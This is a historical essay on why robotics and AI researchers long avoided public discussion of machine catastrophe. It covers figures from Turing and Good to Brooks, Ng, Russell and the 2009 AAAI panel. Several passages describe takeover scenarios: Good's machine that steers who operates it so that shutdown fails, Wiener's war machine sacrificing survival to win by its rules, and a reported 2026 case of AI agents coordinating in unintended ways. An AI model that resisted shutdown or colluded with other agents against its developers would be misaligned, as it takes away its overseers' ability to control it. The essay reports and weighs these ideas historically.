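# Why robotics and AI researchers avoided talk of machine catastrophe, and how that changed

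## What robotics and AI researchers avoided saying, and who said it anyway

For most of the history of robotics and artificial intelligence (AI), researchers seldom discussed in public whether their machines might one day destroy or replace humanity. Novelists and film-makers often returned to the idea, and a few mathematicians took it seriously in print. A reporter still encountered researchers' reluctance to discuss it as late as July 2014.

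The reporter Dylan Love wanted to interview academics and robotics professionals about the popular notion of a robot takeover. According to his Business Insider article, *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse*, four big names in the field declined. A fifth person agreed to talk only on background, which let Love use the information without naming the source. This person said people in the field were reluctant because they feared that talking publicly about such things could hurt their credibility, and because they thought others had already explained the topic well enough.

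This evidence is thin, and weaker than the headline suggests. One reporter made the approaches, one anonymous source supplied the motive, and the article gives no figure for how many people Love tried. A roboticist who declines to answer a question about *Terminator* may be busy, distrust the outlet, or be tired of the question. The anonymous source's two reasons also differ, since one is fear and the other sounds more like boredom. The episode shows only that in 2014 some prominent people in robotics would not discuss the subject with the press, and that at least one insider attributed this partly to concern about reputation.

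*Is a Terminator-style robot apocalypse a possibility?*, the fuller text carried by the Irish news site The Journal, quotes a physicist turned author, the editor of a trade publication, a law professor, the head of an industry association and the chief executive of a company that made farm robots. None was an academic roboticist. The physicist, Louis Del Monte, was alarmed and thought that self-aware machines might come to see people as people see harmful insects. The chief executive, Jorge Heraud, saw nothing to worry about "for a long while". The law professor, Ryan Calo, did not expect machines to surpass human intelligence in the foreseeable future, a view he based partly on conversations with many roboticists and computer scientists. Calo's remark is second-hand, but it is the article's best hint that some researchers kept quiet because they did not believe in the danger.

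### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Newspapers prefer the term "doomsday scenario", which in this report means any account in which machines kill, enslave or permanently displace humanity. Most such accounts involve a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work.

In these arguments, the usual route to superintelligence is the intelligence explosion. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that does it better than people can design a better machine, which can design a better one still, and the process escapes the control of the people who started it. The singularity is the popular name for a future point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding or control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the word famous in *The coming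 technological singularity* (1993), where he treated superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. Later writers blurred the two terms. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats "singularity" as a later name for the intelligence explosion.

An AI winter is a period when funding and credibility collapse because AI researchers have not delivered what they promised. Historians usually count two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. Anyone who entered the field in the early 1970s and stayed had experienced both by mid-career.

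### Three early voices

Warnings are easy to find, so "silence" is a strong word for all this. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compiled a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993. It has thirteen entries for 130 years. Four lead with works of fiction, and the statistician I. J. Good has three more. The timeline undercounts the warnings because Muehlhauser included only the first appearance of each idea, and he called the list incomplete (it omits Norbert Wiener, for example). Even so, the list is short, and few of the people on it built robots or AI programs for a living.

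Alan Turing warned that machines might outthink people before the field had a name. *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk he gave on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, mostly argues that a digital computer with the right program could behave like a brain. Near the end, Turing turned to why people disliked the idea. A thinking machine might be more intelligent than its makers, and even if they kept it down by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species would feel greatly humbled. He compared this with the theoretical chance that pigs or rats might supersede us, which troubles nobody because they have lived alongside people for so long without growing much cleverer. Turing thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. That made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a proper cause of anxiety.

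The talk may also contain the earliest mention of the norm. Turing remarked that speakers on this subject customarily offered "a grain of comfort", an assurance that machines would never have some particular human trait. He refused to offer any. In another radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he went further, forecasting that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser). It is hard to tell how frightened Turing was, since the tone is wry and he did not suggest that anyone stop.

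Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was plainly worried about the dangers of machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" these dangers on the theory that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy by going back over past games and could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

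Wiener argued that a learning machine finds strategies its makers did not foresee, and works so much faster than they do that they may understand what it is doing only after the harm is done. An off switch does not help if they don't realize in time that they need to press it. This argument does not require the machine to be superintelligent. Wiener imagined a machine that learned from war games to run a push-button war. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they actually have.

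Good was unusual in expressing both hope and fear in the same paragraph. He had worked with Turing on code-breaking during the war, and he coined the term "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The documentary film-maker James Barrat, who interviewed Good's friends after his death, reads this as a response to the arms race and other troubles of the time, which people had created but could solve only with better thinking than their own. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat also points to a proviso that later writers tend to omit. The machine would be the last invention humanity need make only if it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Good evidently did not assume that people would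 work that out for themselves.

In his next sentence, Good found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction" (flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the full passage). So someone in the field had already noticed the reluctance in 1965.

Muehlhauser quotes a 1959 paper in which Good foresaw either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and a 1970 paper in which Good explained why pulling the plug would not work. The machine could recommend who should operate it, see that they were well paid, favour older men with no fear for their jobs, and eventually replace them with robots. In the 1970 paper, Good also called for an association to study the matter and hoped that safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. His views seem to have shifted again in old age. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant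 for some thirty years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

### Moravec, and extinction as good news

Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University was the first prominent roboticist to argue at book length that robots would supplant humans, and he welcomed the prospect. He made the argument in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999).

Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026) sets out the arithmetic behind the argument of *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated how many operations a second the neurons of the human retina perform, then scaled that up to ten trillion for the whole brain. He then worked out how much computing a dollar had bought over the previous century, from clerks with pen and paper through mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to silicon chips. Extending that trend, he projected that machines would match the brain's computing power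 in about forty years. He saw no reason for progress to stop there, since machines as clever as people could do what people do, and design cleverer machines. He expected machines to take over the economy and humans to live well off their labour for a while, then quietly fade out like elderly parents.

Moravec wrote openly about the danger. Muehlhauser quotes his admission in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence". Moravec argued that humanity had little choice, because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would finish off any culture that had not grown capable enough to cope. *Robot* is blunter. It compares humans to the marsupials of South America, which placental mammals from the north wiped out within a few thousand years of the two continents joining. It argues that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy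 and space until people could no longer afford to live, though taxes and laws might prevent this, perhaps for a long time. In a 1995 interview, excerpted in Elon University's *Superhumanism*, Moravec called the design of these machines, and of the corporate laws to control them, the most important thing humanity would ever do, though the headline said he wasn't worried, because the robots would love us.

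Moravec had not changed his mind when he was interviewed again in 2026, at age 77. He said that no species lasts forever and that he saw no evil in machines replacing humans, though he acknowledged that the handover might turn into an Oedipal conflict. According to Huxiu, he had wrongly expected engineers to write advanced AI piece by piece, each part with a known function, whereas neural networks learn their abilities from data. He takes this as another reason to think people will not be able to restrain them.

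Moravec was the best known of a small group. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied popular books by roboticists and AI authors and named their outlook "Apocalyptic AI". In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) treats two books by Moravec and two by the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the main texts, with support from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and several others. He argues that these authors, nearly all of whom reject the God of the Bible, follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world. In their account, the body is a prison that learns slowly and then dies, and evolution, taking the place of God, will soon and inevitably bring a new world. People will enter it in new and imperishable bodies by copying their minds into machines, and the dead will return as simulations. These authors also thought this outcome was morally good.

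The religious reading is open to dispute, because a resemblance between two stories does not show that one came from the other. Geraci notes that the authors disagreed about details such as whether minds would leave the body. He also found that popular books about Japanese robotics left out the apocalypse, so the pattern is Western. But the observation about tone is sound wherever the tone came from. In 1999, a reader looking for a leading roboticist's view of machines replacing humanity would have found a hopeful book by Moravec, who expected "antisocial software" to sell poorly and so go out of production.

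Moravec, a respected scientist, predicted the end of human dominance in books for the general public and presented it as something to look forward to, so the field was not entirely silent. But hardly any of his colleagues accepted the forecast and objected to the outcome.

### Joy's essay and the Stanford symposium

The objection came from someone in a neighboring field. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had spent twenty-five years working on networks, operating systems and chips. He had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction. In the autumn of 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him argue that people would become robots or merge with them. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for *Wired* magazine, describes how that conversation, and then Moravec's *Robot*, changed Joy's mind. He came to fear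 robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products, unlike bombs, could copy themselves.

Joy also asked why so few people shared his fear, and why he had not felt it himself until recently. He first asked friends. Danny Hillis, who had co-founded a supercomputer company and whose judgement Joy trusted above anyone's, replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy's own answer was similar but less comforting. He thought people were so used to breakthroughs that they accepted each new one without question, and that scientists caught up in discovery rarely stopped to consider where it led. He believed his colleagues had failed to notice the danger, and his explanation did not involve careers or grants. It was kinder than the one Love's anonymous source would give fourteen years later.

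Soon after the essay appeared, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, brought Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec together at Stanford on 1 April 2000 to debate whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The announcement has a nervous tone. The copy that the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart sent to a mailing list (Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*) assures readers that the books by Kurzweil and Moravec "are not the works of crackpots" and says they may interpret the date as they wish. Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy were among the sponsors. Of the nine people on the platform, who included a radio astronomer, a magazine editor and a nanotechnologist, only Moravec worked on robots.

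Joy described his own view as a minority one. Moravec replied, according to the transcript at organism.earth, that plenty of people were apprehensive and that most of them were simply afraid of change. He said new technologies had always brought new harms, and societies had developed defences much as bodies develop immune systems. He put the chance of stopping this work at "essentially zero", because a firm that improved a process even slightly would grow at the expense of one that did not. In the rest of his talk, he described how he expected robots to develop, from factory vehicles to a robot vacuum cleaner, which he hoped to see before 2010 and whose computer he rated as roughly equal to a guppy. Four generations of general-purpose robots would follow over perhaps thirty or forty years, the last of them able to reason.

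The Foresight Institute's notice *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the afternoon the best debate on machine intelligence in academia in years. The institute promoted nanotechnology and had one of its own people on the panel, so it had an interest in praising the event. Still, the praise suggests that academia had held few comparable debates.

### Who was missing

Most of the speakers who feared a machine catastrophe were not roboticists or AI researchers by profession. Wiener and Good were mathematicians by training, and Joy was a computer architect. The best-known roboticist to address the subject looked forward to the outcome they feared. There were a few exceptions, such as Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics who predicted in the 1990s that machines would come to dominate people.

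Institutions said less about machine catastrophe than individuals did. The field's professional bodies created nothing like the association Good asked for in 1970 within the decade he had allowed, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) did not convene a panel on the long-term future of AI until 2008. The AAAI did not object to the subject as entertainment, and Geraci quotes it in 2007 describing science fiction as "a window to the future".

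It is harder to show that most working researchers kept quiet, because nobody was counting. The evidence is largely remarks by people who noticed an absence: Turing on the customary grain of comfort, Good on science fiction, and Joy on his unworried friends. People who champion a neglected idea tend to exaggerate the neglect, but these three wrote decades apart and for different reasons, and Love's four refusals show that the reluctance continued after 2010. Researchers also had more ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. Moravec, by then at a company that made warehouse robots, once told Geraci in an email that he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it, as Geraci recalled in 2018 for CenSAMM, a British centre that studies apocalyptic movements.

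Researchers avoided the subject for half a century, which is too long to explain by their being busy. They may have thought there was nothing yet to discuss, or they may have been protecting the reputation and funding of a field that had twice lost both. Or some of them may have been worried and kept it to themselves.

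## The view that there was nothing yet to discuss

The people who built robots knew firsthand how little robots could do. A researcher who had spent months getting a mechanical arm to pick up a block had little reason to discuss robots overthrowing humans. Scientists rarely hold meetings about dangers they think are centuries away, and they don't respond to most claims they find silly. If researchers felt this way about machine catastrophe, ordinary professional judgement is enough to explain their silence.

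### What robots could not do before about 2012

For about fifty years, robots mostly could not see or hear. The Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman recalled in his January 2015 slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning by assuming that perceptual input would "somehow" arrive from elsewhere.

A program that plans how a robot should fetch a cup starts with a list of facts, such as that the cup is on the table and the door is shut, and a list of possible actions. Each action has conditions it requires and changes it causes. For example, the robot must be next to the door to open it, and afterwards the door is open. The program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the robot holding the cup. Programs of this kind worked, but a person usually had to type in the facts. A camera supplied only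 a grid of brightness values, and nobody knew a reliable way to get from that grid to "the cup is on the table". Researchers use the term "symbol grounding problem" for the general difficulty of connecting a program's symbols to the things they represent.

Even the field's successes relied on very little perception. In 2005 Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford won a driverless race across the Mojave Desert with a car named Stanley. Selman described the car as driving around "blind". Its lasers measured the shape of the ground ahead, and its software steered for the smooth parts without recognising what the obstacles were.

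Commercial robots were simpler still. Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, described two of his own products in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay on the news site Robohub. He thought the Roomba, iRobot's vacuum cleaner, might have more volition and intention than any other robot. When a sensor in its suction system picked up the rattle of dirt, the Roomba circled the spot until the rattle fell below a set level. But nothing in its software represented people or houses, and it treated a person in its path like any other obstacle. Baxter, a two-armed factory robot from Brooks's next company, stopped when it bumped into someone, but it could not connect that person with the person who trained it.

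Robots had as much trouble handling objects as seeing them. Brooks began programming robot arms at Stanford in 1977, and decades later he still called dexterous manipulation "fiendishly hard" on his website. He could pull his car keys out of his pocket without looking, a task he would not trust to a robot. Programmers also could not make up for robots' poor senses by writing down what everybody knows. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent two decades encoding common sense in millions of handwritten logical sentences, but Brooks judged that no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of the world from it.

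Roboticists saw this evidence every working day, and it made talk of a robot takeover sound absurd. But the clumsiness of robot arms did not refute Wiener's argument, because the checkers program he described had beaten its programmer without eyes or hands.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The best record of what leading researchers thought before the change comes from the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned in 2008 as president of the AAAI and chaired with Selman. The AAAI's page on the panel lists twenty-five members, including Thrun, Andrew Ng, the robot-soccer pioneer Manuela Veloso, the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec were not members. The AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about the loss of human control over machines, citing Good and Vinge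 as sources of those concerns. Two other members, Grosz and Stone, recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz intended a largely internal reflection by the field.

The panel split into three subgroups. David McAllester, a machine-learning theorist, chaired the one on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe's group covered disruptive advances, mostly in the shorter term, and David Waltz's covered ethics and law. After several months of email and telephone calls, nineteen of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

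The chairs chose the place partly for that association, but Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, limited the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments and needed rules urgently, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace its scientists openly called somewhat disappointing.

Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people and organisations outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer-term problems that people could act on.

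The panel still wanted more research. Members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying the full range of behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable for reducing unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on the likelihood and risks of its different versions. Tambe's subgroup asked for work on privacy, on machines that could explain their reasoning, and on smooth transfers of control between machines and people. It also warned that criminals and hostile governments might one day build malware that learned and reasoned about its victims, though the chairs knew of no such case yet. Waltz's subgroup discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system made a costly mistake, and how living with machines that simulated emotions would affect people.

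Panel members disagreed a good deal, despite the word "overall." In *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post, the theorist Lance Fortnow recounted a conversation in which McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, said that a singularity would definitely happen and might happen within a couple of decades. The panel as a whole doubted this, and Fortnow himself thought it would never happen. *Artificial Intelligence Update 28* (2009), a blogger's note on a *New Scientist* article, reported that panel members' guesses for the arrival of human-level AI ranged from 20 years to 1,000. With guesses that far apart, the panel had no shared forecast, and a 20-year estimate is hardly grounds for telling the public to relax.

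The interim report, the field's most considered statement on the subject in that period, also contains almost no argument for the scientists' comfort. Horvitz and Selman proposed to share the rationale, but gave only the remark about slow progress. A final report might have explained more, but none seems to have appeared. The 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, in a book of essays on the singularity, still included the statement that the panel had not yet issued one, and in 2026 the AAAI's page offered only the chairs' report, some slides and a newspaper article. The slides came from a one-hour public session on 15 July 2009 at IJCAI (2009), the field's main international conference, where six members presented highlights and may have given their reasons.

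The meeting failed from the start to reassure the public. The New York Times covered it under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* repeated the alarm, but included a retort from the investor Chris Dixon that the AI researchers he knew were "embarrassed by the lack of progress". Mitchell told the Times that he had gone to Asilomar thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He came away wanting to be more outspoken, though mainly about the collection of personal data, which was a more immediate problem.

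Two computer scientists objected in print. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), Bill Hibbard counted the panel among those voices. He accepted that machines would serve humans but doubted that they would serve all humans. Itamar Arel, in a commentary published with the 2012 reprint, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come before long, named deep learning as a promising niche, and warned that dismissing the scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

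### Brooks and Ng

When famous outsiders began to warn about AI in 2014, Brooks told everyone to relax. He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI anytime in the next few hundred years and, unlike the panel, he gave his reasons at length.

Brooks's case rests on the difference between recognising something and understanding it. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had recently allowed programs to tell whether a picture showed a cat. Such a program did not understand what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It had no goals, and it could not explain what it knew or work out when that knowledge applied. A machine would need all of that to harm people deliberately. It would also need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools to outmanoeuvre people, and enough insight into human motives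 to outwit them.

Brooks did not expect faster computers to provide the abilities a malevolent AI would need. People had built winged aircraft for over a century before researchers got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and that took new mathematics about stalling wings as well as more computing. He considered each of the abilities a malevolent AI would need much harder to achieve. He wrote that with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might bring an AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

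Much of this was accurate about the machines of 2014, but Brooks was arguing against fears of malevolent machines, and the older warnings did not depend on malevolence. Wiener's war machine would destroy the country by following its instructions. Brooks later addressed this kind of case too, arguing that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its assigned goals without understanding the trouble it was causing. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered that the program might understand the trouble and still have no reason to stop, if the people who wrote its objective had left human concerns out of it (Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, 2019).

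The other weak point is the timescale. Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Experts had done no better than amateurs, and both groups tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. Brooks concluded that no one knows, but that makes "centuries" a guess as well, and the study gives no reason to prefer it. Within months, in a 2015 essay excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, he acknowledged that image-labelling programs had done much better than AI practitioners would have predicted.

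Ng, who had been at Asilomar, gave the most quoted statement of the sceptical view. By early 2015 he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He told a reporter for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overcrowding may become a pressing problem if people settle Mars one day, he argued, but nobody can do anything useful about it now. In a written version, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he added that we haven't even landed on the planet.

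Ng's joke is more dismissive than his position. He acknowledged that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and offered translation as evidence. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it, so people must learn in some other way. He did not work on the danger because it was so far off that he did not know how to do so productively.

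### How the forecasts fared

Russell first answered Brooks in *Of myths and moonshine*, his contribution to an online discussion at Edge.org in November 2014. He recalled that Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, had warned on 11 September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell wrote that after an expert calls something impossible, the idea that refutes the claim may come within hours, rather than the centuries that Brooks had in mind.

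The story shows that an expert's confidence that something cannot happen soon is poor evidence when the missing piece is an idea nobody has had yet. One famous case proves little beyond that. Many AI experts have made the opposite mistake and predicted advances too early, and Szilard needed more than five years to get from the idea to a working experiment with uranium.

Selman noted in 2015 that the core of deep learning, which supplied much of what AI had been missing, dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. He wrote that nobody had predicted its success and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. Machine perception then began to work, and he gave this as the main reason for a change of mood among his colleagues.

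Later progress contradicted most of the forecasts about software. One open problem listed in Selman's slides was how to tell whether "it" meant the ball or the table in a sentence about a ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". Present-day language models answer such questions easily. In 2018 Grosz and Stone wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction" because driving a car and folding laundry require very different algorithms. A single language model can now translate, write software and discuss a contract. McAllester did better than most. He had told Fortnow to watch for two milestones. The first, which has arrived, was computers that people could easily converse with, and he expected it to show up in automated help systems that were genuinely helpful. The second was a machine that could build a better version of itself, and then do so again.

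Some of the behaviour that Brooks placed centuries away has also appeared. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, documented AI agents acting together in ways their developers had not intended. The agents were programs and did not need hands or a robot body. The episode falls far short of a catastrophe and does not establish that one is coming. But people had to concern themselves with it within twelve years of Brooks arguing that they would not need to think about anything of the sort for a very long time.

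Brooks's predictions about robots have held up much better. In late 2025, according to a profile in the Deccan Herald, he argued that investors had oversold humanoid robots, that the robots would not match the dexterity of human hands, and that much of the money would vanish over the next fifteen years. He would not stand within three feet of one, because a falling humanoid can hurt people. He still thought that humans would not create intelligence artificially for another 300 years. Other roboticists disagree, including Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics, who thinks a general-purpose robot can be worth having without human-level dexterity.

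Roboticists were right that robots would stay clumsy for a long time, but many of them wrongly assumed that a dangerous machine would have to be a robot. Horvitz followed up the AAAI study by founding the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford, which issues a report about every five years. Its third report supports both points. In November 2026 Robohub noted that the report lists embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, as an open grand challenge. A notice beside Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarizes the report as finding that the technology has "outrun both expectations and governance".

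Ray Perrault, a veteran AI researcher at the research institute SRI, said in 2026 that the field could not have anticipated the pace of the past several years. That is a fair defence of anyone who guessed wrong in 2009, but a weaker defence of the proposal to tell the public that the outcomes were unlikely. A field that cannot anticipate its own pace has no basis for promising that nothing drastic will happen.

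### Whether a distant danger was worth discussing

Researchers who called the danger distant often treated that as reason enough not to discuss it. Their forecast was sensible in 2005, but it justified avoiding the subject only if discussion would also achieve nothing or do harm.

Russell's 2019 article disputes the inference that a distant danger needs no attention yet. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take to build. When to start depends on the time a solution needs as well as on the time left. Russell also rejected Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, because no one is trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas governments and companies were already spending heavily on making machines more capable. He argued that a closer parallel would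 be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, eat or drink there.

The asteroid is an imperfect parallel, since astronomers can calculate an orbit and nobody in 2009 could calculate anything about superintelligence. An emergency programme would have made no sense then, but Russell's main point doesn't depend on an emergency. A field that has pursued human-level machine intelligence since its founding can reasonably spend a little time on what happens if it succeeds, even if its researchers expect success to take a century.

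The asteroid argument doesn't answer Ng's stronger reason, because starting early is only useful if there is something to work on. He may well have been right that there was nothing in 1975. But his own panel had recommended research on verifying what complex systems might do six years before he made the argument in 2015, which is evidence against him. About a month before Ng's interview, Selman's slides suggested more research topics, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour and separate AI modules that monitor a running system. Researchers could work on either without knowing when superintelligence would arrive.

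Some sceptics argued that talk of machine catastrophe did harm. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which opened an Edge.org discussion, Jaron Lanier imagined cheap drones that kill people. He argued that the danger comes from the drones, whether teenagers or an AI program directs them, and that fear of the program distracts people from the political problem of controlling the weapons. Ng made a similar complaint at a Stanford Graduate School of Business event in 2017, saying that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs. These are real harms if attention is scarce, and they are also reasons to discuss the remote danger briefly and accurately. Sceptics who argued against it in essays and interviews were discussing it too.

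Others took a middle course. According to a reader's summary in the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun thought human-level AI was not near and that people should talk about the risk without yet acting on it. Horvitz, who had commissioned the sceptical panel and reported its doubts, went further. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) included the loss of control of AI systems among the topics for AI100, and asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would help. He thought the anxieties deserved an answer "even if they are unwarranted".

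Disbelief therefore explains why few researchers devoted their careers to the danger, but it explains less well why some would not talk about it at all, as Love found in July 2014. Someone who thinks a fear is baseless can simply say so, as Brooks did that November. Horvitz's list of topics hints at another motive. He asked how anxiety about losing control of machines might slow or even stop AI research that could help people. A researcher could sincerely think the danger remote and also want to keep the public calm to protect that research.

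## The view that researchers were protecting their field's reputation and funding

A researcher who thought machine catastrophe absurd could still lose funding if voters came to fear robots or funding bodies came to see AI as a subject for cranks. The anonymous source told Love in 2014 that people in the field feared for their credibility, which is a motive of this kind.

Two catalogues of sceptical arguments record the same reasoning. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists, under the heading "Keep it Quiet", advice to avoid discussing the risks in public because doing so could cost research funding, prompt government regulation and help cause another AI winter. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) adds that some researchers resent even the mention of long-term AI, and that one writer proposed encouraging experts to play down human-level AI to calm the public. Both catalogues come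 from critics of the sceptics, and neither counts how many researchers held these views. Individual cases are better evidence, and one of the fullest comes from Britain.

### The Warwick affair

The Royal Institution in London chose Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, to give its 2000 Christmas Lectures, a series for young people that Michael Faraday started in 1825. Warwick was famous for predicting that machines would soon take over the world. Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) summed up his remedy as people becoming more like machines.

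In 1998 Kevin Warwick's family doctor put a small radio chip in his arm. As Warwick recalled in Archives of IT's *Professor Kevin Warwick* (2019), the chip let a computer track him around his building, open doors for him and say hello at the entrance. It stayed in for about ten days and made news around the world. When the Royal Institution announced that it had chosen Warwick, some scientists called him a "buffoon", according to a profile in Times Higher Education, and others were shocked that he would follow Faraday.

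The organised protest came on 21 December 2000 from the committee of Britain's oldest and largest AI society, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour. Warwick had already given the first lecture, and Channel 4 was due to broadcast it a few days later. Writing for the committee in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) called Warwick a "computologer", someone who uses computer science to predict the future as an astrologer uses astronomy. He put the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who held that computers would never be intelligent, in the same category.

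Colton complained that Warwick had often repeated the claim that today's children would be slaves to robots by the time they were in their fifties. He thought a badge on Warwick's shirt would have done the same job as the implant, and that the stunt trivialised serious devices such as pacemakers. He worried most that the public took Warwick for an AI expert when, in the committee's opinion, most AI researchers did not share his predictions. He therefore called giving Warwick the Christmas Lectures "a danger to the public perception of science".

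Colton then wrote that, to discourage people like Warwick, "we refrain from making predictions about the long-term future of AI". Researchers instead got on with proving theorems, harmonising melodies and finding protein structures. Most evidence for this norm comes from outsiders or mavericks who noticed that such predictions were missing, but here the committee of a professional society described its own abstention. The reason it gave was tactical, and Colton did not say that the long-term future was unknowable or too remote to matter.

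Colton also insisted that the committee did not want to silence Warwick or anyone like him. He wrote that debate about the technological future was important, as long as it was reasoned. But the committee had made that debate difficult, because its members could hardly argue against a forecast about the 2040s while declining to make any forecast of their own. Colton gave no poll or argument to support his statement about what most researchers believed.

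Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000) reported that committee members had considered going further by complaining to the advertising regulator about the Royal Institution's description of Warwick as an AI expert, but had decided against it. They were still considering a conference with the theme "robots won't rule". The Royal Institution had received 28 complaints, and its director of operations, Alan Winter, said a number of them looked remarkably similar. He thought a certain sector of robotics "has it in for Kevin". Warwick dismissed the protest, saying the lectures were about getting children and other people excited about science.

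Ralph Rayner, who had taken his youngest son to all the lectures, agreed with him and wrote to the same newspaper that they were balanced and thought-provoking. He found it sad that academic scientists always seemed to criticise a colleague who reached a wide audience. The producer's summary, Windfall Films' *RI Christmas Lectures 2000*, suggests the lectures were fairly mild. The questions in it are whether humans are being left behind and who will be best suited to thrive in a technological world.

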